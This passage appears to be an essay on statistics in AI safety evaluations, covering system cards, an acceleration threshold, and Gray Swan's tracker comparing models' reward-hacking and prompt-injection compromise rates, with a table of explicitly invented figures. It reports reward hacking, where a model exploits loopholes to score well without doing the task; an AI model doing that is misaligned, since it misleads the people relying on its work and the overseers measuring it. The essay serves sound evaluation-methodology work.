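Choosing the highest score is cautious when testing for dangerous capabilities, because it tends to overstate the danger, but on a safety test it would overstate how safe the model is. Anthropic says it generally presents results from the final model unless it specifies otherwise, so readers need to check the notes on each test for exceptions.

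Outside evaluators may also test a version that the public never gets. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, tested an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2. According to thezvi, this version was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. METR's results may therefore overstate the released model's abilities, which is safer than understating them. Results about behaviour could be wrong in either direction, because further training can make a model more or less willing to misbehave.

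Results are also harder to interpret when safety and capability are tested at different reasoning settings. In August, OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest settings and its capability tests at the highest, to find the upper limit of capability. Both choices are sensible, but they leave untested how safe the model is for a user who selects maximum effort. OpenAI's later honeypot test of GPT-6 Astra is more informative about that user because it was run at maximum effort.

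Readers also need to know when a developer has corrected a card. Anthropic first reported that it had trained Opus 4.5 only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles. It later disclosed that it had reshuffled the public training and test sets and trained on both. It also replaced a chart of public test scores with scores on a semi-private set it had not trained on. The change log at the front of the card records both corrections. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also has a change log. Anyone quoting a safety score should give the date of the version they used.

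### When an interval includes the threshold

thezvi's review of the system card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 shows how much interpretation readers still have to do. He sees "noticeable slippage" on some measures of harmlessness, but he isn't worried, because most of the scores remain very high. He also suspects that the model is often right where the grading rubric marks it wrong.

With the right figures, readers can check each part of that interpretation. If a score falls from 99% to 98% on 1,000 prompts per model, the unpaired p-value is about 0.07, so noise is a plausible explanation. If the rubric is at fault, experts who review the failed responses without seeing the grades should overturn many of those grades. The experts should also review the old model's failures.

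Uncertainty intervals matter most when a decision depends on a fixed threshold. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for models that speed up its AI research, and the company said it did not believe internal use of Mythos 5.2 was doubling its rate of progress. thezvi objects, citing an estimate that progress was 1.88 times as fast, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28. The analysts who made the estimate refitted their statistical model 100 times, and 32 of the results were 2 or higher.

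The estimate is below 2, but the interval includes 2, so the data don't establish which side of the threshold the true value is on. Neither a critic trying to show that progress had doubled nor a developer trying to show that it had not could do so with these data, so the verdict depends on which of them has the burden of proof. To meet the standard of a non-inferiority test, Anthropic would have needed an upper limit below 2.

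thezvi reports that Anthropic acknowledged meeting the threshold the day after the release. Its stated reason was its expectations for future models, because the policy covers acceleration that the company expects as well as what it observes.

Published intervals can also be too wide for comparing models. thezvi writes that Anthropic's general index of capabilities has wide error bars, but in his experience the measurements contain much less error. This may be partly because the models answer the same questions. When they do, much of the uncertainty in their separate intervals cancels in the difference between their scores, so a developer should also publish an interval for that difference.

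### Gray Swan's tracker

Outside evaluators can solve some of these problems by testing every developer's models in the same way, but this was uncommon for safety in 2024. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) cite a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which evaluators had used only 12 on the leading models by March 2024. In response, they ran the same five benchmarks on 24 models. They also complained that outside tests were often opaque. The UK's AI Safety Institute, for example, had published results for five models without naming them.

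Gray Swan (2026) names the models in its newer Frontier Hazard Tracker, which it launched on 1 December with 17 benchmarks. One benchmark measures *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits a loophole to get a good score without completing the task. iAfrica reports rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, across 25 scenarios.

Neither iAfrica's article nor Gray Swan's press release gives the number of runs or a confidence interval, but the percentages imply a minimum number of runs if every scenario had the same number and each run was scored as either a hack or not a hack. With 26 runs per scenario, or 650 in all, 26 hacks would round to 4.0% and 27 to 4.2%. A rate of 4.1% takes at least 27 runs per scenario, or 675 in all.

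Suppose there were 40 runs per scenario. Each model would then have had 1,000 runs, with 8 hacks by Astra and 41 by one of the Claude models. If all the runs were independent, the difference of 3.3 percentage points would have a standard error of 0.69 points and a p-value of about two in a million.

But repeated runs of one scenario are not independent. For a claim about new situations, the scenarios are the units, and the evidence depends on how the hacks are spread among them:

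| Where Claude's 41 hacks occurred (invented) | Scenarios where Claude hacked more than Astra | Standard error of the gap, in points | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 in one scenario, 1 in another | 2 | 3.2 | 0.50 |
| Spread over 5 scenarios | 5 | 1.4 | 0.06 |
| Spread over 10 scenarios | 10 | 0.9 | 0.002 |

The p-values in the table come from the exact McNemar test, with scenarios in place of prompts, and apply if Astra did not hack more than Claude in any scenario. The gap is then significant only if Claude hacked more in at least six of the 25 scenarios, however many times Gray Swan ran each one.

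The uncertainty about a single rate can be just as large. If a model always hacks in some scenarios and never in others, a rate of about 4% means it hacks in one scenario out of 25. The Wilson interval then runs from 0.7% to 19.5%, which includes Astra's 0.8%.

The largest differences remain under this pessimistic treatment. iAfrica reports reward-hacking rates of 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. If every scenario were all or nothing, Grok would have hacked in about 13 of 25 and Claude in one, and an exact paired test of that difference would give a p-value of at most about 0.002. The 12-point gap between Grok and Gemini would be less than one standard error in an unpaired comparison, so which of the two hacks more often would remain uncertain.

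Someone who cares only about these 25 scenarios can treat each run as the unit of analysis, and Astra's lead over Claude would then be well established. But most readers of a public ranking want to know which model is less likely to cheat on their own tasks, and Gray Swan would answer that better by adding scenarios than by repeating the existing ones.

iAfrica's article and the press release also don't quite match. Gray Swan gives a range of 0.7% to 9.5% for a group of five models with the lowest rates, and GPT-6.2 Astra is not among them. iAfrica, drawing on reporting by TechCrunch, gives GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% as the lowest rate of all. Both can't describe the same set of results, since a model at 0.7% would rank ahead of one at 0.8%. The difference of 0.1 points is trivial, but it is a reminder that a live tracker needs dated versions as much as a system card does.

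### Two hundredths of a ranking

Two Google models did best in the tracker's prompt injection results. Attackers compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5%. The order of these two models means very little, because an unpaired test would need about 45,000 independent scenarios per model for a 0.2-point difference to be statistically significant.

Rates this low are also sensitive to the judge's errors, which accumulate over the 15 attacks. If those errors were independent, a false-alarm rate of one in 650 could by itself produce Argon's 2.3%. People would have to review Argon's recorded failures to find out how many were real. No plausible false-alarm rate would explain the difference between Argon and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which attackers compromised 94.3% of the time.

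Nvidia helped Gray Swan develop 12 of the 17 benchmarks, yet Nvidia's own model did poorly, which is mildly reassuring about the tracker's independence. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It says it pays for its public tests itself, keeps control over the findings and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. It promises public access to the underlying results. If those include the outcome of every scenario, anyone can replace the invented figures in the table above with real ones.

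### What published benchmarks leave out

The problems with reporting begin with how benchmarks are designed, before a developer runs them. *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, by Bean, Hafner and colleagues, describes a systematic review of more than 400 benchmarks from leading machine learning and language processing conferences. About half of the papers did not clearly define what the benchmark was meant to measure, and the vast majority departed from best practice in at least one of five areas.

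That last result may be less bad than it sounds, because a benchmark can easily fail at least one of five checks. If each benchmark had an independent 30% chance of failing each check, about 83% of benchmarks (1 − 0.7⁵) would fail at least one. The failure rate for each check is more informative.

The missing definitions are the more serious finding for safety. Bean and colleagues give "harmlessness" as an example of a term with no single agreed meaning, and argue that a stated definition at least lets others judge whether a benchmark covers their case. Without one, two developers can report precise gains in "harmlessness" while measuring different behaviour, and confidence intervals won't reveal the mismatch.

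They also recommend separating the behaviour of interest from other skills. For example, a test may require answers in a particular data format and mark a model down for getting the format wrong. Suppose an old model gives a safe but badly formatted answer to 2% of prompts, and the grader counts those as failures. A new model that has only learned the format will appear two percentage points safer. Reporting formatting errors separately would reveal this and would take almost no effort.

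The review covers published benchmarks, whose builders had to satisfy academic reviewers. It provides little evidence about the private tests in system cards, which may be better or worse. Singh's smaller study of compressed models suggests that vendors' claims have similar gaps.

Newer kinds of test will probably make good reporting harder. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that moving from a model to a system to several interacting agents adds "a lot more sources of variance". An evaluator has to either hold each source fixed and document it, or let it vary and include it in the uncertainty interval. Holding every source fixed gives a narrower interval, but the result then applies only to the documented conditions.

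### Who requires any of this?

Much of what is asked of developers is voluntary. In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a document that President Trump unveiled at the White House. According to NPR, the companies promised to monitor their systems' capabilities and whether the systems follow human intentions and values, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

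An outside auditor can check things that readers can't, such as how many checkpoints a developer tried and whether it chose the judge before seeing the results. But NPR found that evaluators work without a uniform set of rules, have less power than the companies they assess and face possible conflicts of interest. Without shared rules, two auditors could reach opposite verdicts on the same gain because one required a non-inferiority test and the other accepted "no significant regression".

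Developers are free to ignore technical guidance, such as the statistical methods that Keller and colleagues set out for NIST. Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, but the code helps companies comply with the AI Act, which is binding law.

Binding rules can specify in detail which statistics must be reported. New York City's rules for hiring tools, for example, require counts and rates even for the small groups that an auditor leaves out of the comparison. A similar rule for safety scores could require the number of prompts, the number of failures and the number of runs per prompt. Developers already have these figures, and publishing them reveals nothing about how to attack a model.

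Requiring the result for every prompt would go further, because readers could then run paired tests. Developers could number the prompts and keep the text private, so that nobody could train on it. When outsiders run the test, developers who can match the prompt numbers to their own logs could still learn which kinds of scenario their models fail. An evaluator who plans to reuse the test could instead publish the interval for the difference between each pair of models.
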